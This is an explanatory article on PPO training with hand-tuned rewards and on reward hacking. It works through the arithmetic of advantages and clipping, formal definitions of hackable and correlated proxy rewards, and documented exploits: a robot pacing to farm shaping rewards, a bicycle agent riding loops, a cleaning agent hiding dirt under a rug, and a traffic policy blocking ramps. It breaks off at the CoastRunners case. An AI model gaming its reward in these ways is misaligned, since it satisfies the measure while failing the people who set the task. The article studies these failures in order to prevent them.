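# Reward hacking and instability in PPO with hand-tuned rewards and a learned value model

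## How does PPO turn a hand-written reward into behaviour?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) introduced it as a simpler replacement for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an earlier method that uses more complicated mathematics to keep each change to the network within a set limit. In many applications the reward is a formula that a person wrote and tuned by hand, and training can then go wrong in two ways. The network may settle on behaviour that raises the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Training may also become erratic, and the network may lose what it had already learned, sometimes permanently.

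PPO is nine years old and still widely used. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard for training robot policies in simulation before moving them to real robots, and note that it is often the only algorithm popular training frameworks support. Their paper argues for two alternatives that train clearly faster than PPO. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) still treats PPO as a common baseline for legged robots because it is simple to implement and works well with thousands of parallel simulations. Language model developers also use PPO and related algorithms, some of which keep its clipping rule but drop its value model.

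### States, actions and returns

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. Its set-up illustrates each of the basic terms.

The *state* is the robot's situation at one instant. The network receives measurements of it: the velocity of the body, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of each joint, the previous action, and the distance to the ground at 108 points around the body. An *action* is a set of target positions for the joints, and the robot gets a new one 50 times a second. An *episode* is one attempt from a fresh start, and it ends when the robot crashes onto its body or after 20 seconds.

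The *policy* is the network that chooses the actions. It outputs a probability distribution over actions, and during training the computer draws each action at random from that distribution. The randomness lets PPO compare what happened after different actions in similar situations, which is how it learns.

After each action the environment returns a reward, $r_t$, a single number. The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of all rewards from there to the end of the episode, usually discounted:

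$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. At a common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, 100 steps is two seconds.

PPO trains a policy to achieve a high expected return. *ContractionPPO* (2026), which builds a locomotion controller on PPO, states this objective in the standard form: maximise $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $\theta$ denotes the policy network's parameters. The reward is the only description of the task that enters the calculation, so PPO cannot take into account anything the designer cares about but leaves out of the reward.

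### The reward as a weighted sum

Robot rewards mostly have the same shape. For a simulated two-legged walker, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, paid this at every step:

$$r = v_{\text{fwd}} - 10^{-5}\lVert u \rVert^2 - 10^{-5}\lVert f_{\text{impact}} \rVert^2 + 0.2$$

The first term is forward speed. The next two subtract a little for joint torque ($u$) and for hard impacts ($f_{\text{impact}}$). The constant 0.2 is a bonus for each step the walker stays up. The episode stops when the walker's centre of mass drops below 0.8 metres, so a walker that falls gets no more of the bonus. Over a full episode of 2,000 steps, the bonus adds up to 400 points, as much as the speed term would add for walking at 0.2 metres per second throughout.

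Rudin's reward for ANYmal has nine terms. Each weight in the table also carries a factor for the length of the time step.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | closeness to the commanded horizontal speed | 1 |
| Angular velocity tracking | closeness to the commanded turning rate | 0.5 |
| Linear velocity penalty | minus squared vertical speed of the body | 4 |
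| Angular velocity penalty | minus squared roll and pitch rates | 0.05 |
| Joint motion | minus squared joint accelerations and speeds | 0.001 |
| Joint torques | minus squared torques | 0.00002 |
| Action rate | minus squared rate of change of the joint targets | 0.25 |
| Collisions | minus the number of collisions | 0.001 |
| Feet air time | time each foot spends in the air, less half a second | 2 |

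Rudin and colleagues measure closeness by passing the error $x$ through $\phi(x) = \exp(-\lVert x \rVert^2/0.25)$, which is 1 for a perfect match. A robot that should move at 1 metre per second scores about 0.37 on this term if it moves at half that speed, and about 0.02 if it stands still. A robot that is standing still therefore gains very little from its first small movement forwards and much more from the movements after that.

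The weights range from 0.00002 to 4, mostly because the terms have different units (squared torques are much larger numbers than squared vertical speeds). The weights also determine how much extra torque is acceptable in exchange for a slightly closer match to the commanded speed. Physics doesn't determine the right trade-off, so people find it by watching the results. Rudin and colleagues report that their robot always learned to trot but often dragged a leg or held its body oddly high or low, and that they had to do some tuning of the weights to get a policy suitable for the real robot. When they used the same recipe on Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would walk.

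Hand-written rewards often have many terms. The reward in *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) has 19. Seo and colleagues say humanoid rewards usually have 20 or more, which in their view makes tuning hard and training brittle; they used fewer than ten. More demanding tasks also add terms. *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (2026), which uses PPO to train a humanoid to pull a two-wheeled cart, has separate groups of terms for the cart's motion, balance, grip on the handles and smooth movement. The survival bonus sometimes has a large weight. *HLO-AMP* (2026) gives it a weight of 5, compared with 10 for the task itself.

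The designer does all this work because PPO can only strengthen behaviour that the robot has already shown. If the reward were 1 for crossing a room and 0 for everything else, an untrained humanoid would fall over and collect 0 in every episode, and those identical rewards would not distinguish good actions from bad ones. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) reports a form of this problem even with a reward for forward speed. Its simulated walker had to clear a hurdle by luck now and then before it could learn to jump, and with only tall hurdles on the track it would almost never clear one.

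Designers add *shaping terms*, extra rewards that guide learning towards a goal the robot would rarely reach by chance. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a success flag matches the designer's intention well but is often too sparse to learn from, while shaping speeds up learning but may pull the policy away from that intention. Designers look for a tolerable balance by trial and error, which the paper reports some people call "graduate student descent". Heess and colleagues add that even small changes to a hand-written locomotion reward can produce unexpected behaviour.

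### One iteration, in order

PPO trains two networks. The policy, or actor, picks the actions. The *value model*, or critic, predicts the return that the current policy will get from a state $s$; this prediction is written $V(s)$. Training repeats the same cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

In each cycle, many copies of the policy first run in parallel for a fixed number of steps, and the computer stores every state, action and reward, along with the probability the policy gave each action it took. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 robots for 24 steps each, which makes 98,304 samples per cycle. Those 24 steps cover about half a second of an episode that can last 20 seconds, so nearly every recording ends mid-episode. PPO then uses the value model's prediction for the last state in place of the rewards that would have followed, which is called *bootstrapping*.

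Next the value model makes a prediction for every state in the batch, and PPO compares each prediction with what came one step later. The difference is the one-step error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The value model's forecast before the action is $V(s_t)$. The action yields an actual reward and a new state, from which the model makes a new forecast. A positive $\delta_t$ means that the reward and the new forecast together are better than the original forecast.

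One step is a short time in which to judge an action, since its effects may show only later. PPO therefore adds up the errors that follow, with shrinking weights. This is *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which the 2015 paper named and analysed:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The sum runs to the end of the recorded segment and gives the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the value model predicted. The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate uses only the first error and depends heavily on the value model. At 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and for a finished episode the estimate equals the observed return minus $V(s_t)$.

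A small case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a robot arm reaches, grips and lifts, and only the lift pays. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the value model predicted 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for the three states. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and $\lambda$ be 0.95. With a single possible reward of 1 and no discounting, each prediction is simply a forecast of the chance of success. The episode ends after the lift, so the value after that is 0. The one-step errors are

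- $\delta_1 = 0 + 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$
- $\delta_2 = 0 + 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$
- $\delta_3 = 1 + 0 - 0.8 = 0.2$

The advantages are easiest to compute from the back. The last one is just its own error, 0.2. The middle one is $0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.39$, and the first is $0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.39 = 0.4705$. Other settings of $\lambda$ would have given different credit to the same three actions:

| | Reach | Grip | Lift |
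|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.4705 | 0.39 | 0.2 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The reach earned no reward itself, but it gets the most credit, 0.95, because the forecast at that point was only 0.5 and the episode then went well.

Many implementations then rescale the advantages, usually by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation; Heess and colleagues do this in every batch. Multiplying every reward weight by ten leaves the rescaled advantages unchanged, so only the proportions between the weights affect the policy update. Subtracting the average also means that an action with a positive advantage can lose probability if the rest of the batch did better.

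PPO then updates the policy to make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Collecting data takes time and computation, so PPO goes through the same batch several times (each pass is an *epoch*), splitting it into smaller chunks and adjusting the network after each one. In the 2017 paper, Schulman and colleagues say that reusing data this way with the ordinary policy-gradient method often causes destructively large changes to the policy. To track how far the policy has changed, PPO computes the ratio of each recorded action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data.

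$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as the epochs go by. The quantity that PPO maximises is the *clipped objective*,

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the batch, $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2, and "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 by 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 by 1.2.

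If the probability of the reach, which has an advantage of 0.4705, has gone from 0.20 to 0.26, the ratio is 1.3. The unclipped product is $1.3 \times 0.4705 \approx 0.612$ and the clipped one is $1.2 \times 0.4705 \approx 0.565$. The objective uses the smaller value, so this sample contributes 0.565, as it would at a ratio of 1.25 or 1.5. The slope there is zero, so the sample no longer pushes the probability in either direction.

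If the reach instead had an advantage of −0.4705 and its ratio had still risen to 1.3, the unclipped product would be −0.612 and the clipped one −0.565. PPO uses the smaller, unclipped product, so the gradient is not zero and pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the gain from moving further in a direction the sample favours, but does not weaken the correction of a move in the wrong direction.

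The last job is to fit the value model, which PPO does by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and a target:

$$L^{\text{VF}} = \left(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2$$

The simplest target is the return that followed each state. In the example, that return is 1 from every state, so the three losses are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, and fitting raises all three predictions slightly. Over many episodes, some successful and some not, the prediction with the smallest squared loss is the average return.

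Implementations arrange these two updates differently. Heess and colleagues ran one loop for the policy and then a separate one for the value model. Where both share a single network, Schulman and colleagues combine the policy objective, the value loss and an entropy bonus into one objective, $L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 L^{\text{VF}} + c_2 S$. $S$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities, and rewarding it keeps the policy trying different actions. In both arrangements, the advantages are computed with the value model from before the update. The 2015 paper explains why with an extreme case. If the value model were first fitted perfectly to the new batch, every one-step error would be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from. After the update, PPO discards the batch and collects another with the new policy.

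### Why train a value model at all?

PPO could do without predictions and raise the probability of actions that preceded high returns. These updates would be correct on average, but noisy. A return adds up the rewards from everything that happened after an action, including the effects of hundreds of later actions and of the terrain, so the effect of any one action is a small part of a large and variable number. Schulman and colleagues note that the problem grows with the length of the task.

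Subtracting the value model's prediction removes much of that variation. Suppose a robot usually collects about 1,000 points on flat ground and about 300 on stairs. Without a value model, a clumsy action on flat ground followed by 950 points looks far better than a good action on stairs followed by 350. Subtracting the predictions gives the first action −50 and the second +50. The prediction depends on the state and not on the action that followed, so subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it does reduce the number of samples needed to find that direction.

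The 2015 experiments, which updated the policy with TRPO because PPO did not yet exist, suggest how much to rely on the value model's predictions. For balancing a pole on a cart, tested over 21 random seeds, the best results came with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99. For the two-legged walker, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99. On a third task, in which the walker had to get up from lying on its back, a value model always helped, and it made little difference whether $\lambda$ was 0.96 or 1. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias because errors in the value model then affect the advantages. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise because more data does not average bias away.

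They also point out that the value model resembles hand-written shaping. The one-step error has the form of a shaped reward, in which the policy gets credit as soon as it moves to a state with better prospects. In the robot-arm example, the reach gets its 0.1 immediately because the forecast rose from 0.5 to 0.6. A shaping term does a similar job, but a person decides in advance what counts as progress.

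### What clipping does and does not limit

In the 2017 paper, Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 at a setting of 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, though it was negative because of a very bad result on one task, a running two-legged "half cheetah". The main alternative to clipping was a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best version of this penalty averaged 0.74.

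Once a sample's ratio leaves the permitted range, clipping stops that sample from pushing it further out, but all samples share one network, so updates from other samples can still do so. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that this can happen and concludes that PPO does not strictly bound the ratio. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) also questions whether clipping effectively limits how far the policy moves over several epochs. Practitioners often add a second safeguard. Rudin and colleagues, for example, cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) whenever the KL divergence exceeds twice its target.

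Clipping also restricts rare actions more than common ones in absolute terms. With a ratio limit of 1.2, an action with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping removes its gradient, while one with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. *BandPO* (2026) describes this as an obstacle in language-model training, because good but rare choices become more likely very slowly.

These arguments all concern the size of the step. Its direction depends on the advantages, which are calculated from the reward and the value model's predictions of it. If a formula gives a high reward to the wrong behaviour, PPO moves towards that behaviour in moderate steps. The 2017 comparison could not have revealed this problem because it measured success by the total reward itself.

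*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example that measures success separately from the reward. A language model wrote eight reward functions for making a robot arm press a button, and PPO trained a policy on each for one million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Some of the gap may be luck, because PPO results vary with the random seed, but the algorithm and training budget were the same for all eight rewards.

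## Why can the highest-scoring policy fail the task?

The highest-scoring policy can fail the task if the reward formula gives a bad policy a higher expected return than every good one. Even a perfect optimiser would then find the bad policy. Improving PPO cannot fix this, because the fault is in the formula.

To study the fault on its own, researchers compare two reward functions. The *proxy reward*, $\tilde{R}$, is the one the algorithm optimises, such as Rudin's nine-term sum. The *true reward*, $R$, represents the intended goal. Designers usually can't write down the true reward, or can write it only as a success flag too sparse to learn from. $J(\pi, R)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the reward $R$.

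### Wrong weights, wrong concept, too narrow a scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty proxy rewards into three kinds and illustrates each with traffic in which a learned policy drives some of the cars.

*Misweighting* means that the proxy reward has the right terms but the wrong relative weights. Suppose a city wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, and uses acceleration as its measure of emissions. If the weight on acceleration is too small, the best policy under the proxy will burn a lot of fuel to save a little time. Robot rewards are prone to misweighting because people set the weights by watching the results.

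*Ontological* misspecification means that the proxy measures the wrong concept. For example, congestion could mean a long average commute or a low average speed. In ordinary traffic these occur together, but they don't if a car stops for good. Suppose 20 cars are on a highway and one is waiting on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 drive at 25 metres per second. If it never merges, the other 20 don't have to slow down and can drive at 30, which raises the average speed to 28.6, counting the stopped car as zero. But the average commute grows without limit because one driver never arrives.

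A proxy with too narrow a *scope* measures the right thing in too few places or over too short a time. For example, a reward based on traffic speed only on highways gives a policy a higher score for pushing congestion onto local streets.

The boundaries are not sharp. Leaving a term out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which sounds like misweighting, but Pan and colleagues class a pandemic-control reward that ignores political cost as ontological. The distinction is still useful because new weights can fix misweighting, but no choice of weights will make average speed show that a driver is stuck on a ramp.

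### When two rewards rank policies differently

Every practical reward simplifies the goal somehow, so it would help to know which simplifications are safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal treatment of this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a pair of rewards *hackable*, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with

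$$J(\pi_1, \tilde{R}) < J(\pi_2, \tilde{R}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_1, R) > J(\pi_2, R).$$

Switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ increases the proxy return but reduces the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each reward assigns a value to each room, and the robot receives the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

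| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | What the proxy gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Nothing reversed |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Nothing reversed |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone |

In the first row, where the designer forgot the kitchen altogether, the pair of rewards is unhackable only if the robot always cleans a room or never does. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, as a PPO policy does in training. For example, a policy that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else earns 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The first policy scores higher under the proxy, and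 the second scores higher under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. A nontrivial proxy that ignores some detail of the goal, and so scores two policies equally when the true reward does not, must therefore rank some other pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

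The reason is that returns are linear in *visit counts*. The visit count $F_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The return is then a weighted sum of these counts, and the rewards are the weights:

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F_\pi(s,a)$$

Unless the two rewards rank policies identically, some small change in the counts raises one weighted sum and lowers the other. In the cleaning example, if the robot cleans the attic slightly more often (up 0.05) and the kitchen less often (down 0.1), the proxy return rises by 0.05 and the true return falls by 0.05. Because stochastic policies can adjust their action probabilities by any small amount, there is always at least one policy in the set from which such a harmful change is possible.

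Considering only policies that score close to the best possible proxy return, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. Both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction, so the theorem applies to them too. In a finite set, the policies are isolated points, so a harmful direction may not lead to another member of the set. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts are not all the same, some non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy is unhackable. A designer might not think of that proxy, and there may be few to choose from. In an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies, they found that rewards can produce 12 of the 24 conceivable rankings. For each of those 12, a simplified reward could make only one particular pair of policies tie without making all four tie.

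The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It establishes that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not how far apart their true returns are or whether training would ever move from one to the other. The definition is also symmetric, so an excellent policy with a poor proxy score counts as evidence of hackability, even though it does no damage if training never finds it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. But they do rule out proving safety from the reward alone. If a hand-written reward ranks policies differently from the intended goal, some further restriction is needed, either on which policies are possible or on how hard the algorithm optimises.

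### Judging a proxy against ordinary behaviour

If a definition of reward hacking makes almost every proxy hackable, it can't separate a sensible proxy from a hopeless one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that optimising $-R$ would also lower the true reward $R$, but nobody would call that reward hacking, because $-R$ was never a plausible stand-in for the goal. They also want a threshold for how poorly a policy must perform to count as reward hacking, since a mediocre policy has not necessarily hacked anything.

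Their solution to both problems is a *reference policy*, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer has in mind when writing the reward. A proxy is *correlated* if, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, it tends to be high where the true reward is high:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\tilde{R}(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}}\right)\left(\frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right)\right] = r > 0$$

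This is the usual correlation coefficient. Here $J$ is scaled so that it equals the average reward per visit, and the two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the rewards under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy ends up with a lower true return than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

In the traffic example, the reference policy is a standard model of human driving and the true reward is minus the total commute time. With human-like driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed passes the test. But people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation doesn't reflect what happens if a car does. The policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on average speed blocked the ramps. Its median true reward over five runs was about −57,400, against −2,280 for the reference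 policy. They found the same pattern in four other environments, including a simulated pandemic and insulin dosing for diabetes: the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but optimising it led to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieved.

Compared with the definition by Skalse and colleagues, this definition captures why the designer trusted the proxy and why that trust failed. Optimisation moves the policy into situations the designer never pictured. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds a training method on the definition and stresses that the proxy and true reward may differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches.

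Under this standard, whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of reference policy. A robot that exploits a flaw in its reward counts as hacking if it walks worse than the reference, but not if it walks better. For robots trained from scratch, there may be no obvious reference. An untrained policy mostly falls over, so a correlation between the proxy and the goal under that policy is weak evidence that the proxy is sound.

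### A reward that pays for pacing

Shaping terms can create this kind of fault even when the designer starts with a good reward. For example, suppose a robot is ten steps from a goal. The base reward is 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. To guide the robot, the designer adds +1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away from it. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and there is no time limit.

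Walking straight to the goal earns ten step rewards, worth 9.56 after discounting, and a bonus worth $0.99^9 \times 10 = 9.14$, or about 19 in total. Alternatively, the robot can take one step forwards and one step back for ever. It then collects 1 on every second step:

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{0.0199} \approx 50$$

Pacing earns more than twice as much reward as arriving. Under the highest-scoring policy, the robot walks nine steps, stops just short of the goal and paces there, for a return of about 54. A designer who saw only the first nine steps would think that training had worked. The arrival bonus would have to be almost 49 for finishing to score higher.

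In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe a real case of this problem, in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in loops and collect the shaping reward repeatedly.

Charging the robot 1 for each step back would stop the pacing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found the general form of that repair, which is now known as *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that says how promising it is, and pays the discounted change in potential at each step:

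$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Written out over an episode that starts in $s_0$, with each payment discounted in the usual way, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The potential of every state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so after $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ is left. The first term vanishes if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, or if the episode is long enough that $\gamma^T$ is close to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy therefore gets the same extra amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Skalse and colleagues would call the shaped and base rewards equivalent.

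For the robot, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, which is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forwards now gives a reward of $0.99 \times (-9) + 10 = 1.09$, and the step back gives −0.90. The returns of four policies are as follows.

| Policy | +1 per step towards the goal | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Pace at the start | 50.3 | 10 |
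| Walk nine steps, then pace | 54.1 | 10 |
| Walk to the goal | 18.7 | 19.1 |

All four policies receive exactly 10 from the shaping, and only the walk to the goal adds the bonus. Loops earn the robot no more than standing still. (Without discounting, standing still would earn nothing, and the shaping rewards around any loop would sum to zero.) Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start from that undiscounted rule and note that its general form is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy. A shaping term without this form may preserve the best policy in one environment and change it in another.

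If the shaping never changes which policy is best, it may seem odd that it helps at all. The one-step error that PPO computes gives the answer. With shaping, and with value predictions $V$, it becomes

$$\delta = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = r + \gamma\big[V(s') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[V(s) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

This is the error that PPO would compute without shaping if the value model predicted $V + \Phi$. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate for the value model, and it matters most early on, before the model has learned much. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved a matching result for algorithms that learn Q-values, which predict the return from each action in each state. Such an algorithm makes the same updates with potential-based shaping as it would without shaping if the potential were added to its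 initial Q-values.

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under whatever reward it is added to, even a bad one. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a robot in a five-by-five grid where it could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The base reward came from a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt. Osei added potential-based shaping that guided the robot towards the dirt and, once it was carrying some, towards the bin. The trained robot reached a sensor count of 23 out of a possible 24, but it hid dirt twice and delivered none. It learned with a deep Q-network rather than PPO, on a single layout, but the fault didn't depend on the learning algorithm. Osei also wrote two policies by hand, one that always hid the dirt and one that always delivered it, and they averaged 24.0 and 23.9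 on the sensor across 20 layouts. Because the base reward didn't favour delivery over hiding, shaping could not make delivery the better policy.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid running, observes that most successful applications in robotics use direct shaping terms, which lack even this limited guarantee. Rudin's reward for the time each foot spends in the air is one such term. It changes which policy is best. A designer who wants a particular gait may intend that change, but then the term is part of the goal and needs the same scrutiny as the rest.

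### What happens when experts tune rewards by hand

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards this way. The participants came from four US research universities and had all used, researched or studied reinforcement learning in depth; 17 were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates.

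In this deliberately small task, an animal lives on a grid, four by four for most participants and six by six for the first twelve, with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and is hungry again as soon as it stops eating. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each participant had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward consisting of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The participants who designed the ten best agents would win $10.

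Participants could have used the true score as the reward, because every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% added shaping. Booth and colleagues then checked each submitted reward by computing its best policy with value iteration, a planning method that needs no trial and error, so a failure to learn could not affect the result. For 53% of participants, the best policy under their reward did not solve the task in every layout. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones.

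One participant's reward shows how this happens.

| State | True score | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

The best policy under the rewards in the right-hand column is to drink forever and never eat, even though the values seem reasonable as a list of how pleasant each state is. An animal that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step, about 60 over an episode, at no risk. If the food is nine steps away, the animal has only a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty ($0.9^9$), and every step spent hungry and thirsty subtracts 1 from the total reward. As with the pacing robot, repeatedly collecting a small reward for partial progress scores higher than reaching the goal.

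Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to this way of thinking. They found that 83% of participants judged states by how good they were at that moment. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time, even though PPO and the other algorithms optimise the accumulated sum.

The study also looked for *overfitting*, in which a designer tunes the reward to one algorithm or setting and it then does badly with others. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One gave up a reward that scored about 138,000 over a full training run with DDQN, an algorithm based on Q-values, for one that scored about 1,000. The 68% figure needs some caution because participants only had to produce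 a single good agent, so they had no reason to care how their reward would do with an algorithm they weren't using, and because a large loss with any one of the three algorithms was enough to meet the criterion.

Larger computer experiments in the same paper are less open to that objection. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the food-and-water task with Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents achieved. They then lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means identical order. One reward gave +0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. It was among the worst at 0.99 but did well at 0.8. For 107 rewards written by participants, the ranking under PPO had a correlation of 0.25 with the ranking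 under A2C, a closely related algorithm, and −0.04 with the ranking under DDQN. The best of the 107 for both PPO and A2C was the true score with no shaping.

These results come from one small grid, where an agent can learn from the true score. That isn't a practical option for a humanoid robot. The results still mean that a reward that produced good behaviour in one set-up may have worked because of that set-up, and may need retuning if the algorithm or discount factor changes. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define two separate rewards, one to specify the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn. Designers can then change the second and still use the first to measure the result.

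## Which rewards have agents exploited, and does more training make it worse?

Most well-documented exploits involve a reward for something an agent can do repeatedly, such as hitting targets that reappear or regaining health it has just lost. Exploitation got worse with longer training or larger networks in several experiments but not in others, and only some of these experiments used PPO.

### The CoastRunners boat

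OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The post doesn't name the algorithm and is older than the PPO paper, so the case is evidence about rewards in general.

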